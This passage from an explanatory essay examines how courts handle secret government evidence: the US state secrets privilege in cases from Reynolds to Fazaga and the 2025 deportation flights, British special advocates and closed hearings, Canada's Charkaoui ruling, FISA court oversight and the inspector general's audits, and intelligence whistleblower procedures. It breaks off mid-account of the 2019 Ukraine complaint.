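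They asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to reopen the case, and it declined. They then sued in a lower court, where a judge dismissed the suit in 2004, partly because he thought the report might have revealed developments in Air Force engineering even if it revealed nothing about the secret equipment. In 2005 an appeals court held that the Air Force's statements had an "obviously reasonable truthful interpretation", under which the secrets included the workings of the bomber as well as the equipment it carried. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

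These rulings do not establish that the report deserved protection, because the families had to prove that the Air Force had defrauded the Court, which is much harder than showing that it had overstated the need for secrecy. The engineering argument is also weak, because the Soviet Union had built its own copy of the B-29 by 1948, although American modifications might still have interested it. A judge who had read the report in 1950 could have removed the few sensitive passages and given the widows the findings about maintenance.

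### How losing evidence came to end whole suits

Elsea and Liu describe three situations in which courts dismiss a case after upholding a *Reynolds* claim. In the first, the plaintiff cannot make even a basic case without the secret evidence. In *Halkin v. Helms*, people whom the CIA had targeted claimed that the National Security Agency had intercepted their communications. They could use public evidence to show the targeting but could not show the interception, so they lost.

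A suit can also end because the defendant needs the secret evidence to defend itself. A job applicant named Molerio alleged that the FBI had rejected him because of his father's political ties. The FBI said it had a lawful reason that it could not reveal. In 1984 an appeals court examined the claim privately, accepted that the reason was genuine and lawful, and dismissed the suit without Molerio ever hearing the reason.

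Courts have dismissed entire lawsuits when they thought the secrets were so central that any trial might expose them. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian officers had seized him at the end of 2003 and handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for months. The agency had apparently mistaken him for someone else. He sued George Tenet, the CIA's former director, and companies that he said had helped to transport him. Newspapers had covered his case widely, and President Bush had acknowledged the detention programme. An appeals court nevertheless ruled in 2007 that the suit could not proceed. It reasoned that to prove who had done what, El-Masri would have to show how the CIA staffed and supervised its operations, and that the defendants would need similar evidence to answer him.

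That October, the Supreme Court declined to hear El-Masri's appeal, and the CIA told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it had lacked a sufficient basis for detaining him. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account in 2012 and ordered Macedonia to pay him 60,000 euros. The European court reached its conclusion about his treatment without American classified documents, although its judgment was against Macedonia, which had no CIA operations of its own to protect.

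In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men sued a Boeing subsidiary that they said had planned CIA flights taking them to secret detention and torture. The government intervened to claim the privilege before the company had answered the complaint. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case by 6 votes to 5. The majority assumed the men might be able to prove their claims from public evidence, but thought the company could not defend itself without an unacceptable risk of exposing secrets. It suggested the men ask Congress or the executive for compensation. The dissenting judges wanted the trial court to consider the actual evidence before deciding whether a trial was possible.

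The dissenters had the better argument about procedure. At the start of a suit, a judge can only predict which evidence the parties will need and whether it will leak. Dismissing the suit early because of that prediction makes a rule about evidence work almost like the *Totten* bar, even though the detention programme was public knowledge.

Dismissal does not always favour the government. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered a dispute over a cancelled contract for a stealth aircraft. The contractors said they had fallen behind because the government had not shared what it knew about stealth technology, and no court could test that defence without revealing the technology. The Court left both sides "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door", so the government could not use the courts to recover payments it had demanded back. Secrecy can also end ordinary commercial suits.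 Lidgett (2026) reported in *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* that in August 2026 the government defeated a patent and copyright claim over object-identification software after invoking a national security privilege.

### The two Supreme Court decisions of 2022

Abu Zubaydah, the detainee whose interrogation the Senate study had examined, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment for use by Polish prosecutors, who were investigating a CIA prison where he said he had been held. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison was in Poland, but the American government would neither confirm nor deny it. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Supreme Court upheld the government's claim of privilege and ordered his request dismissed.

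The majority distinguished press reports and foreign findings from official confirmation. It reasoned that foreign intelligence services cooperate partly because they expect the CIA to keep such arrangements secret, and that testimony from CIA contractors would amount to confirmation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the prison's location was no longer a secret and suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. The majority's reasoning makes sense in general but is less persuasive when the foreign country's own prosecutors are asking for the evidence. Under the decision, a litigant cannot defeat the privilege merely by showing that the secret is already widely known.

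The other case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, began in 2011, when three members of Muslim communities in Southern California sued the FBI. They alleged that the bureau had paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to gather information on people at several mosques simply because they were Muslims. The FBI said the operation had focused on fewer than 25 people and was meant to prevent terrorist attacks. Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the privilege over information about whom the bureau had investigated, why, and how. The trial judge read classified declarations explaining the claim but did not read the underlying evidence before dismissing most of the suit.

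The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the lawsuit. It held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had replaced the privilege in cases about electronic surveillance with a procedure in which judges privately read surveillance records to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. In March 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the statute does not mention the privilege and its procedure addresses a different question. A judge using the procedure decides whether surveillance was lawful, while a judge considering the privilege decides whether disclosure would harm national security. Elsea and Liu expect the same reasoning to apply to other statutes that let judges read classified evidence, so Congress would probably have to say so expressly if it wanted to limit the privilege.

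### What the Fazaga order of April 2026 left open

The 2022 decision left open whether the suit had to end. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed that at least some of the information was privileged, but again refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' claims of religious discrimination. It held that a secret defence could justify dismissal only if the defence would succeed. To decide that, the trial judge would have to read the secret evidence privately and weigh it against the plaintiffs' evidence.

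In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, government lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Ninth Circuit's ruling. They argued that the privilege removes evidence from a case, so a judge cannot use it to decide who should win. Under their rule, plaintiffs can lose because of a defence that no judge has tested. The Ninth Circuit's rule avoids that, but plaintiffs could still lose to evidence they cannot see or answer, unless a lawyer with a security clearance could contest it for them.

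The plaintiffs had relied on sworn declarations by Monteilh, the informant, for their central allegation. From June 2025, he sent both sides' lawyers a series of statements withdrawing much of what he had said. He described the declarations as "50-60% lies" or half-truths, said he had wanted revenge on the FBI for allowing his arrest, and claimed that the operation had lawfully followed specific evidence. The government asked the trial judge to investigate immediately, but the judge chose to wait for the Supreme Court.

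On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment. Its order in *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026) directs the trial court to reconsider the case in light of "recent factual developments" and the government's motion to dismiss. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government had mainly wanted a ruling on whether judges must use privileged evidence to decide a defence, and had proposed this kind of order as an alternative.

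The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling therefore no longer binds lower courts, but the Supreme Court did not say that it was wrong or decide which of Monteilh's accounts is true. The FBI's records of what its agents told him might help settle that, but the government's privilege claim may cover them. If the trial judge disregards Monteilh's original declarations, the plaintiffs may not have enough evidence to continue, and the suit could end without resolving the dispute about secret defences. A day after the order, the UCLA Center for Immigration Law and Policy's *CILP Response to SCOTUS Decision on Muslim American Surveillance Case* (2026) still described the operation as targeting Muslim Americans. A faculty director of the centre is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

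### The deportation flights of 2025

On March 15, 2025, James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, ordered the Trump administration to stop removing Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law on citizens of hostile nations. Two planes had left Texas during a break in the hearing. Hours after the written order, officials handed the passengers to a prison in El Salvador.

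Boasberg wanted to know whether the government had disobeyed him. As he recounts in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he asked five questions: when and from where the planes took off, when they left American airspace, when they landed abroad, when the passengers left American custody, and how many people the government had removed solely under the 1798 law. He offered to receive the answers privately, in a classified setting if necessary.

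The government took nine days to claim the state secrets privilege. At the first hearing, its lawyer offered to provide details in private, then said he had none to give. Two days later another lawyer refused to share them even with the judge alone, and would not say whether they were classified. By then Secretary of State Marco Rubio and President Trump had shared a three-minute video of the planes, the guards and many passengers' faces. On March 18 the government agreed to submit a private declaration if Boasberg ordered one. He did, and the next day, a few hours before the deadline, the government first said it was considering the privilege.

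*Administration invokes state secrets privilege to shield info on deportation flights* (Faulders and Charalambous, 2025) reports that sworn statements from three cabinet officials accompanied the administration's formal privilege claim on March 24. Rubio argued that foreign partners would be less willing to work with the United States if they thought such details might reach third parties, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. That argument could justify withholding diplomatic conversations, but it is harder to apply to take-off times, which journalists had already reconstructed from public flight-tracking data. Ashley Deeks told NPR (2025) that the claim was notable because the government was resisting questions from the judge himself rather than from opposing lawyers.

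The ACLU of D.C.'s *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2025) avoided much of the problem by arguing that Boasberg already had enough information to find a violation. He agreed, and in April 2025 he found probable cause for criminal contempt, relying partly on the government's admission that the planes had landed abroad after his written order. He doubted the privilege claim, KEYT reported, but did not need the withheld details. The Supreme Court had already vacated his original order because the plaintiffs should have sued in Texas, but he held that the government had to obey the order until a court set it aside.

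In April 2026 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ended the contempt inquiry by 2 votes to 1. The majority called the inquiry an improper intrusion into executive decisions on national security, according to CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights*. The government had meanwhile identified Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, as the person responsible for letting the flights continue. The full appeals court reconsidered the panel's decision on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reported that the judges often seemed sceptical of the government's position but did not indicate when they would rule.

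Boasberg reached a finding despite the privilege claim, but he did not test the claim itself, so officials could use it again. In May 2025, Rubio (2025) claimed the privilege over discussions with El Salvador about Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had deported there by mistake. He cited his earlier declaration about the flights as resting on similar reasons.

### Whether judges should have to read the evidence

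The government has good reasons for wanting deference. Besides the mosaic argument and the risk to foreign cooperation, Sauer and colleagues point out that even letting a judge read the secret evidence in private could lead to leaks. They quote a 2005 appeals court decision holding that courts need not "play with fire". They also warn that a trial without the secret evidence might produce an unjust result because the defendant could not tell the whole story.

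These are better arguments against publishing evidence than against showing it to a judge. Congress already allows the government to submit classified evidence privately when it defends sanctions, terrorist designations and orders excluding suppliers from federal contracts. In those cases the government usually wants the judge to read the evidence because it supports the decision. In a criminal prosecution the government may have to disclose important evidence or drop the charge. When someone sues over secret conduct, however, the government can win by keeping the evidence secret, so officials have an incentive to claim that too much must stay secret.

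The Justice Department addressed that incentive with an internal policy, which Holder issued in 2009. The main alternative was the State Secrets Protection Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2008 and again in 2009. Committees in both chambers approved versions of it, but neither chamber held a final vote. The two approaches differ mainly in who checks the government's claim:

| | Justice Department policy | State Secrets Protection Act |
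|---|---|---|
| Who checks the claim | A committee of senior department officials, then the attorney general | The judge |
| What they examine | Mainly the agency's own written justification | The evidence itself, or a sample if there is too much |
| Harm required | Significant harm to national defence or foreign relations | Much the same |
| If secrecy would block a credible claim of wrongdoing | The department refers the matter to an inspector general | The judge looks for an unclassified substitute so that the suit can continue |
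| What a litigant can enforce | Nothing | The judge's ruling, which either side can appeal |

The policy also forbids using the privilege to hide illegal acts or avoid embarrassment. But the officials who apply it work for the government that is defending the suit, and *Fazaga* partly supports Wells's doubts about the policy. The government reviewed its claim again in 2022 under an updated policy and once more before its 2025 petition, and kept the claim both times, although the Ninth Circuit thought some of the information might no longer need protection after so many years. The reviewers may have been right, but nobody outside the executive branch can check their reasoning.

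Requiring judges to read the evidence would probably have helped the *Reynolds* widows, because the report at issue in their case was mostly about maintenance. It would have helped El-Masri less, because a judge might well have agreed that details of CIA operations were secret. He needed a way to continue without those details. The bill's provision for substitutes might have supplied one, such as an official admission that the agency had held him.

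Congress may not have the power to impose such rules. Sauer and colleagues contend that the privilege rests partly on the president's constitutional duties, so the government would have grounds to challenge a statute restricting it. The Constitutional Accountability Center replies that judges developed the privilege as an ordinary rule of evidence, without relying on the Constitution. If so, Congress can change it by statute. In 2022 the Supreme Court decided *Fazaga* without choosing between these views.

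## Having someone with clearance argue the other side

A judge who reads secret evidence in private still hears only the government's account of it. When the appeals court examined the FBI's reason for rejecting Molerio, nobody present had an interest in showing that it was false, and Molerio could not rebut it because he had never heard it. In *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, the law professor Laura Donohue (2019) warns that private and one-sided hearings raise the risk of poor decisions.

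Even a sceptical judge can go wrong after hearing only one side of a case. Phillips, Hoffmann and colleagues (2009), in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, quote the appeal judge Stephen Sedley, who thought it "seductively easy" to decide at that point that the case has no answer. He said most lawyers have called a respectable witness whose evidence seemed conclusive, then watched ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination discredit it.

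Since 1997, Britain has tried to provide cross-examination of secret evidence through special advocates. These are barristers with security clearance who see the evidence and contest it for the person who is not allowed to see it.

### How a special advocate works

The idea reached Britain through a 1996 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights on Britain's attempt to deport Chahal, a Sikh activist, as a security risk. The court accepted that governments sometimes have to rely on confidential evidence, but pointed to a Canadian procedure in which a cleared lawyer questioned the state's witnesses. Britain copied this for deportation appeals and later for other decisions about suspected terrorists. The Justice and Security Act 2013 then allowed civil courts generally to use closed material procedures, hearings in which the government relies on evidence its opponent cannot see. An American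 judge who accepts a state secrets claim has to exclude the evidence, whereas a British judge can keep it in the case and hear argument about it in a closed hearing.

The details vary by type of case, but the usual steps are these:

1. The government's law officers appoint the advocate. The Government Legal Department's *Apply to the Advocate General’s Panel of Northern Ireland Special Advocates*, a recruitment notice from 2026, asks for at least five years' experience as an advocate and a high-level security clearance.
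2. The advocate talks freely to the person and the person's ordinary lawyers about the allegations they already know.
3. The government hands over the secret file. From then on the advocate may contact the person only with the court's permission, and the government learns of any request and can object. The person may still write to the advocate, who can do no more than acknowledge the letter.
4. In a closed hearing, the advocate argues that parts of the file need not be secret. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would harm the public interest, but must consider ordering a summary.
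5. The advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses and argues about what the remaining secret evidence proves.
6. The judge issues one judgment for everybody and another that only people with clearance may read.

The restriction on contact causes most of the difficulty. Duncan Ouseley, a judge who heard many of these cases, thought advocates could usually test whether evidence was reliable, expose contradictions and suggest innocent explanations. But they cannot offer an explanation that only the client knows. If a secret report places a man at a meeting in Damascus on a date when he was in hospital in Leeds, his advocate may challenge the informant's reliability without discovering that the man has an alibi.

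### The duty to tell the person the gist

The leading British case concerned control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on people the government suspected of terrorism but did not prosecute. To impose one, a minister needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion and a belief that the order was necessary to protect the public. The government told one man under such an order, AF, that he had links with extremists, and he showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. Both sides then agreed that the open evidence could not justify the order, so the case against him rested on the secret file. The government told another man, AE, that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree", which he could only deny.

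Lower courts disagreed about whether such hearings were fair. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that a person had no absolute right to learn even the essence of the accusation, and that judges could ask whether disclosure would have made any difference. Sedley dissented because he thought nobody could know that in advance.

The government's lawyers argued that an absolute right to disclosure would override other people's right to life and leave a serious gap in the protection the state could offer. They also said that judges made allowances for suspects' lack of knowledge and that special advocates could compensate for it.

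In February 2009 the European Court of Human Rights rejected most of this in *A v United Kingdom*. It held that a special advocate cannot do the job "in any useful way" unless the person being represented knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. The court's example was an allegation that someone had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The accused could offer an alibi without learning who had reported him. The hearing would be unfair if he received only general assertions and the secret evidence was decisive.

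That June, nine Law Lords held that the rule applied to control orders, however convincing the secret evidence was. Lord Phillips thought the old approach had carried little risk of unjust results, since reasonable suspicion is a low threshold and judges could sometimes be sure that a suspect had no answer. But he accepted that a system should not rely on judges to spot those cases, and that people punished without explanation, and their families, would understandably resent it.

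UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* describes the result as a simple choice for the home secretary between disclosing more and giving up the order. The government gave up the orders for both AF and AE. Unlike the American privilege, this arrangement discourages exaggerated secrecy, because a British minister who withholds too much loses the case. Baroness Hale had noted in an earlier case that authorities elsewhere, "if pushed", found they could disclose more than they first thought.

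The rule does not cover every closed hearing. In August 2025 police stopped Fahad Ansari, a solicitor who represents Hamas in a legal appeal, at a Welsh port and copied the contents of his phone. According to Computer Weekly's *Police do not have to explain to lawyer Fahad Ansari*, the phone held case papers and other data going back 15 years. In March 2026 Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled that the police did not have to give Ansari the gist of their reasons if doing so would damage national security. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* explains that the judge saw no middle ground between cases where a person is entitled to the minimum set out in *AF*, such as detention or asset freezing, and cases where the statute lets national security prevail. He put the phone seizure in the second group because, like a search warrant, it imposed no legal obligations on Ansari.

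Losing control of a phone is less serious than living under a curfew, so a lower standard is defensible. But the lower standard leaves Ansari relying mainly on a special advocate. The European court had said that an advocate without instructions can achieve little, and this problem applies equally to phone seizures and control orders.

### Canada's ruling in Charkaoui

Canada's courts lacked the safeguard that Britain thought it was copying from Canada. Under Canadian immigration law, ministers could sign a certificate declaring a non-citizen a security threat. A judge then decided whether the certificate was reasonable, partly on evidence the person never saw. Canada detained Adil Charkaoui, a permanent resident from Morocco, under one of these certificates in 2003. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the procedure violated the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The judge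 could read all the evidence submitted, but could not investigate independently and had no informed opponent to point out what was missing.

The court gave Parliament a year to write a better law. It discussed two possible models: British special advocates, and an older Canadian arrangement in which lawyers for a review committee could question the person even after reading the secret file. Parliament chose something closer to the British system, in which advocates needed a judge's permission to contact the person. In 2014 the court upheld the new law, but said that judges should be generous with permission and that the person must always receive a minimum amount of information. By then Charkaoui's certificate had collapsed, after a judge ordered the government to disclose more in 2009 and ministers withdrew the evidence instead.

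### What the advocates say is wrong

British special advocates have become some of the system's most persistent critics. Martin Chamberlain, the judge who decided Ansari's case, was a special advocate in 2012 when he compared closed hearings to Kafka's *The Trial*. A paper from the Society of Conservative Lawyers describes how another advocate, Angus McCullough, distinguishes the unfairness that is inevitable when one side cannot see the evidence from the unfairness the government adds by giving advocates too little support.

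Complaints of the second kind are easier to fix, yet the government took years to respond to them. The 2013 act required a review after five years, but the government did not appoint Ouseley, by then retired, to carry it out until 2021. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced a joint submission to him from 33 special advocates who between them had experience of every case under the act. The advocates also responded publicly to the government's submission, but UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) noted that the public could not read that submission.

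By April 2024 the government had still not replied to Ouseley's November 2022 report, and 25 advocates, 16 of them senior barristers, told the attorney general that they could not in good conscience take new appointments. They made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). Their refusal put some pressure on the government, which can hardly call a closed hearing fair if nobody is there to contest the evidence.

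The UK government replied to Ouseley's review on May 29, 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election, as the Law Gazette pointed out. In the foreword to *The Government response to the independent report*, the minister wrote that closed procedures properly balance open justice against national security, and that the review had made this very clear. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) expressed "profound disappointment" and said the government had rejected some important recommendations. The government can fairly argue that some claims could not go ahead without a closed procedure, but that doesn't explain why advocates should lack staff or training. According to the 2026 recruitment notice, the office that supports advocates will have new premises in Northern Ireland, so the government may have accepted part of the criticism.

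The kinds of cases that need advocates have also changed. Ministers argued for the 2013 act with legal claims about Guantánamo and rendition in mind, but the blogger Mark Thompson (2026), in *The Motion What I Wrote*, found from the government's annual reports on the act that recent cases mostly concern the conflict in Northern Ireland. He also reports that nobody has ever applied to revoke a court's permission for a closed hearing, although the act allows it.

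Even well-supported advocates can be deceived. Prospect's *Why the Hillsborough law campaigners are right to be resolute* describes a High Court finding that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had misled the court, two oversight bodies and the special advocates. The case began when the government tried to stop the BBC from naming an MI5 informant. MI5 claimed it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents were. In fact, an officer had told a BBC reporter that the man was an agent. Reading the secret file had not exposed the falsehood, which emerged because the reporter knew what the officer had said.

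A closed hearing can still lead to more openness. Apple and several campaign groups asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, to consider the home secretary's power to order a company to maintain the technical ability to help with surveillance. The government would not say publicly whether it had given Apple such an order. The tribunal held a public hearing, a private one without the campaign groups, and a closed one without the campaign groups or Apple (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Jason Beer, a barrister instructed by the tribunal, argued in support of whoever was absent. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the order existed, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). In *Zubaydah*, the US Supreme Court had protected a fact just as widely reported, though that fact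 concerned cooperation with a foreign government.

### The American surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in Washington hears government requests to wiretap or search people suspected of working for foreign powers. The target doesn't know about the request, so they can't instruct an advocate. Targets can also rarely object later, whereas defendants in ordinary criminal cases can often challenge a wiretap.

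Many people work on an application before the judge rules on it. An FBI agent describes the facts, and supervisors and lawyers at the bureau approve the request. A Justice Department lawyer drafts the application and usually sends the court an advance copy, and the judge may ask questions. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that normal investigative methods would not produce the information. After the attorney general or a senior deputy approves the application, the judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it.

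All these people work for the government except the judge, who has to trust the facts they present. In 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the Woods Procedures, which require an agent to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement and a supervisor to check it.

Since 2015, Congress has required the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to keep a list of at least five cleared experts who can serve as amicus curiae, or adviser to the court. The judges must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless they find it inappropriate, and may appoint one in any other case. The adviser can argue for privacy but does not represent the target. Most applications depend on facts about one person rather than a new legal question, so the duty to appoint seldom applies to them.

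In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to require advisers in more cases, including sensitive ones involving political candidates or the press, but the bill containing the change never became law. A narrower 2024 act generally requires an adviser when the court reviews the government's rules for collecting foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and it confines advisers to the issues the court identifies. For applications to watch Americans, it requires the court to designate lawyers to assess the evidence in writing and point out weaknesses. This is the closest the court has come to having someone challenge the facts, though the lawyers still cannot speak to the target.

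### What the inspector general found in the files

The case for such a challenge rests largely on two checks by Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general. In December 2019 he reported on four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. After examining more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 witnesses, his staff found 17 significant errors or omissions.

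The omissions were especially damaging. The FBI did not tell the court that Page had for years told another US agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, or that a key source for a former British spy's reports about Page had contradicted parts of them. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and later pleaded guilty to a crime. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had caused the decision to seek surveillance, but he was not satisfied with the explanations he received. In 2020 the Justice Department conceded that the last two applications had not established probable cause.

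Horowitz then audited 29 applications concerning Americans to check whether the Page case was unusual (Horowitz 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). His staff chose them from more than 700 that eight FBI field offices had submitted over five years. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of them, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The staff compared the other 25 with their Woods files and found problems in all of them, with an average of about 20 unsupported, poorly supported or inconsistent statements per application and about 65 in one.

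The FBI could have discovered this itself. Its own reviews and the Justice Department's had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications from the same offices, even though agents knew in advance which applications the reviewers would examine. But nobody at FBI headquarters had studied the results as a whole.

These counts may make the applications look worse than they were, because a statement can be true without a supporting document in the file. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), a follow-up by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, reports that the Justice Department had told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications. The department considered four of them material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision, and concluded that none had undermined probable cause. Many of the rest were wrong dates or small departures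 from a source document. Officials found support outside the Woods files for another 209 statements. The audit also found that, out of more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 had Woods files that were missing or incomplete.

In one of the four material errors, an application told the court that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that he had said so to provoke the police.

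The results suggest careless record-keeping more than widespread unlawful surveillance. But the Justice Department judged the seriousness of its own errors, and the inspector general deliberately offered no opinion on that. His initial check compared applications with their supporting files and did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out. Such omissions had done much of the damage in the Page case, so the check cannot establish that the Page applications were exceptional. An opponent would look for omitted facts.

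### Summaries in criminal trials

American criminal defendants get more help, because the government has to prove its case and cannot convict someone on evidence it hides from the jury. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them delete classified passages from documents they owe the defence, or replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. The judge may consider this request without hearing from the defence. If the defendant wants to use classified information at trial, the judge first holds a closed hearing on whether it is admissible. The government may then propose a substitute, which the judge must accept if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability" to make a defence.

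If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure, but the judge can then dismiss the charges, exclude a witness or decide a disputed point in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors face much the same choice as a British minister after *AF*. Defence lawyers with clearance often read classified documents that they may not discuss with their clients, so they can have the same problem as special advocates. But they have represented their clients from the start and can keep talking to them about everything else.

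Zacarias Moussaoui, prosecuted over the September 11 attacks, wanted testimony from captured members of al-Qaeda, who might say that he had no part in the plot. The government refused to produce them. In 2004 an appeals court allowed written statements drawn from summaries of their interrogations in place of their testimony, borrowing the approach of the 1980 act. At his sentencing trial in 2006, jurors heard that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, had said Moussaoui was meant for a later operation. They did not sentence him to death, and three of them wrote that he had known little about the attack plans.

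Moussaoui's lawyers could not question Mohammed or check the summaries against a recording. The CIA had told the trial judge in sworn declarations that it had no recordings of the interrogations she asked about. In October 2007, more than a year after the sentence, prosecutors told her that the declarations were wrong and that the agency had found two videotapes and an audiotape. They said the recordings did not mention Moussaoui.

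## Hearing from insiders who dispute the reason

Moussaoui's lawyers could not have known that the CIA's sworn declarations were wrong, but people at the agency had made the recordings. Judges and special advocates work from the file that officials give them, and often only an insider can tell that the file is false or incomplete. An insider who disputes a secret reason can record a dissent, complain to an inspector general, go to the intelligence committees, resign or tell the press. The options later in this list tend to reach more people and carry more risk.

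### Recording a dissent

Some documents include space for dissent, and the State Department's intelligence bureau used it in the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq. A written dissent gives later reviewers a dated record of the objection, but only people allowed to read the document can see it, and they can ignore it.

Analysts can also refuse to change a judgment their superiors dislike. In March 2025 President Trump justified removing Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act partly by claiming that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, disagreed. Joe Kent, then chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the council to rewrite its findings "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", according to Barnabi in *Senate confirms Joe Kent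 to head Counterterrorism Center*. The council's assessment of April 7 still concluded that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang.

The council's head, Michael Collins, and his deputy lost their posts, and Gabbard accused them of politicising intelligence. Barnabi relies heavily on Senate Democrats for her account, but Kent's own words support the central charge. A freedom of information request made the assessment public in May, seven weeks after the deportation flights landed, and citizens could then compare it with the president's claim.

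### What an inspector general can do

An inspector general reports both to the head of the agency and to Congress. *IC Inspector General*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, traces the office to a 1978 law that created inspectors general for federal agencies. In 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, Congress gave the CIA an inspector general appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In 2010 it added one for the intelligence agencies as a whole. Unlike a special advocate, an inspector general can question employees and look for documents that are not in the file.

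Hearing from insiders helped in the case of the CIA's detention programme. In early 2003 the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, opened a review after a senior official reported abuses and other employees said they feared human rights violations. His classified report of May 2004 found that interrogators had not waterboarded detainees in the way Justice Department lawyers had approved. He also found no evidence that the plots the CIA said it had stopped were imminent. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not adopt its own study until more than eight years later.

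But Helgerson could only recommend changes. The programme continued, and in 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the work of Helgerson's office.

### Taking an "urgent concern" to Congress

In 1998 Congress created a procedure for intelligence employees and contractors to report an "urgent concern" to its intelligence committees. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), an urgent concern can be a flagrant abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. Differences of opinion about policy do not qualify. An employee can therefore use the procedure to report that officials lied to the committees about the grounds for an operation, but not to object that the operation is unwise.

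| Step | Deadline | Who can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee or contractor complains to an inspector general, or to a designee who passes the complaint on | 7 days for a designee | The designee |
| The inspector general decides whether the complaint is credible and urgent, and if so sends it to the agency head | 14 days from receipt | The inspector general |
| The agency head sends it to the intelligence committees, with any comments | 7 days from receipt | The agency head, by refusing |
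| If the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately, the complainant may go to the committees directly, after notifying the agency head | None | The agency head, by delaying the security instructions that the complainant must follow |

An agency head with a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the director of national intelligence or, for the four defence intelligence agencies, to the secretary of defense. The inspector general must tell the complainant about each action within three days. The complainant cannot ask a court to review how an official handled the complaint.

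The 1998 law offered no specific protection against reprisals. President Obama added some protections in a 2012 directive. Congress wrote them into statute in 2014 and addressed gaps in the protection of contractors in 2018. Employees who say they have suffered a reprisal must first use their own agency's review. They can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external review, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*. Perry (2014), in *Intelligence whistleblower protections*, notes that different rules apply to reprisals against someone's job and reprisals against their security clearance.

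These protections have large gaps. An agency can defend a dismissal by showing that it would probably have dismissed the person anyway. Inspectors general must keep a complainant's name confidential unless disclosure is unavoidable, but DeVine points out that this duty does not bind legislators or journalists who learn the name. These laws also do not protect anyone who takes classified information to the press.

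### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, about a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complainant had not heard the call but, based on other officials' descriptions, alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and urgent, and on August 26 he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, who had seven days to forward it.

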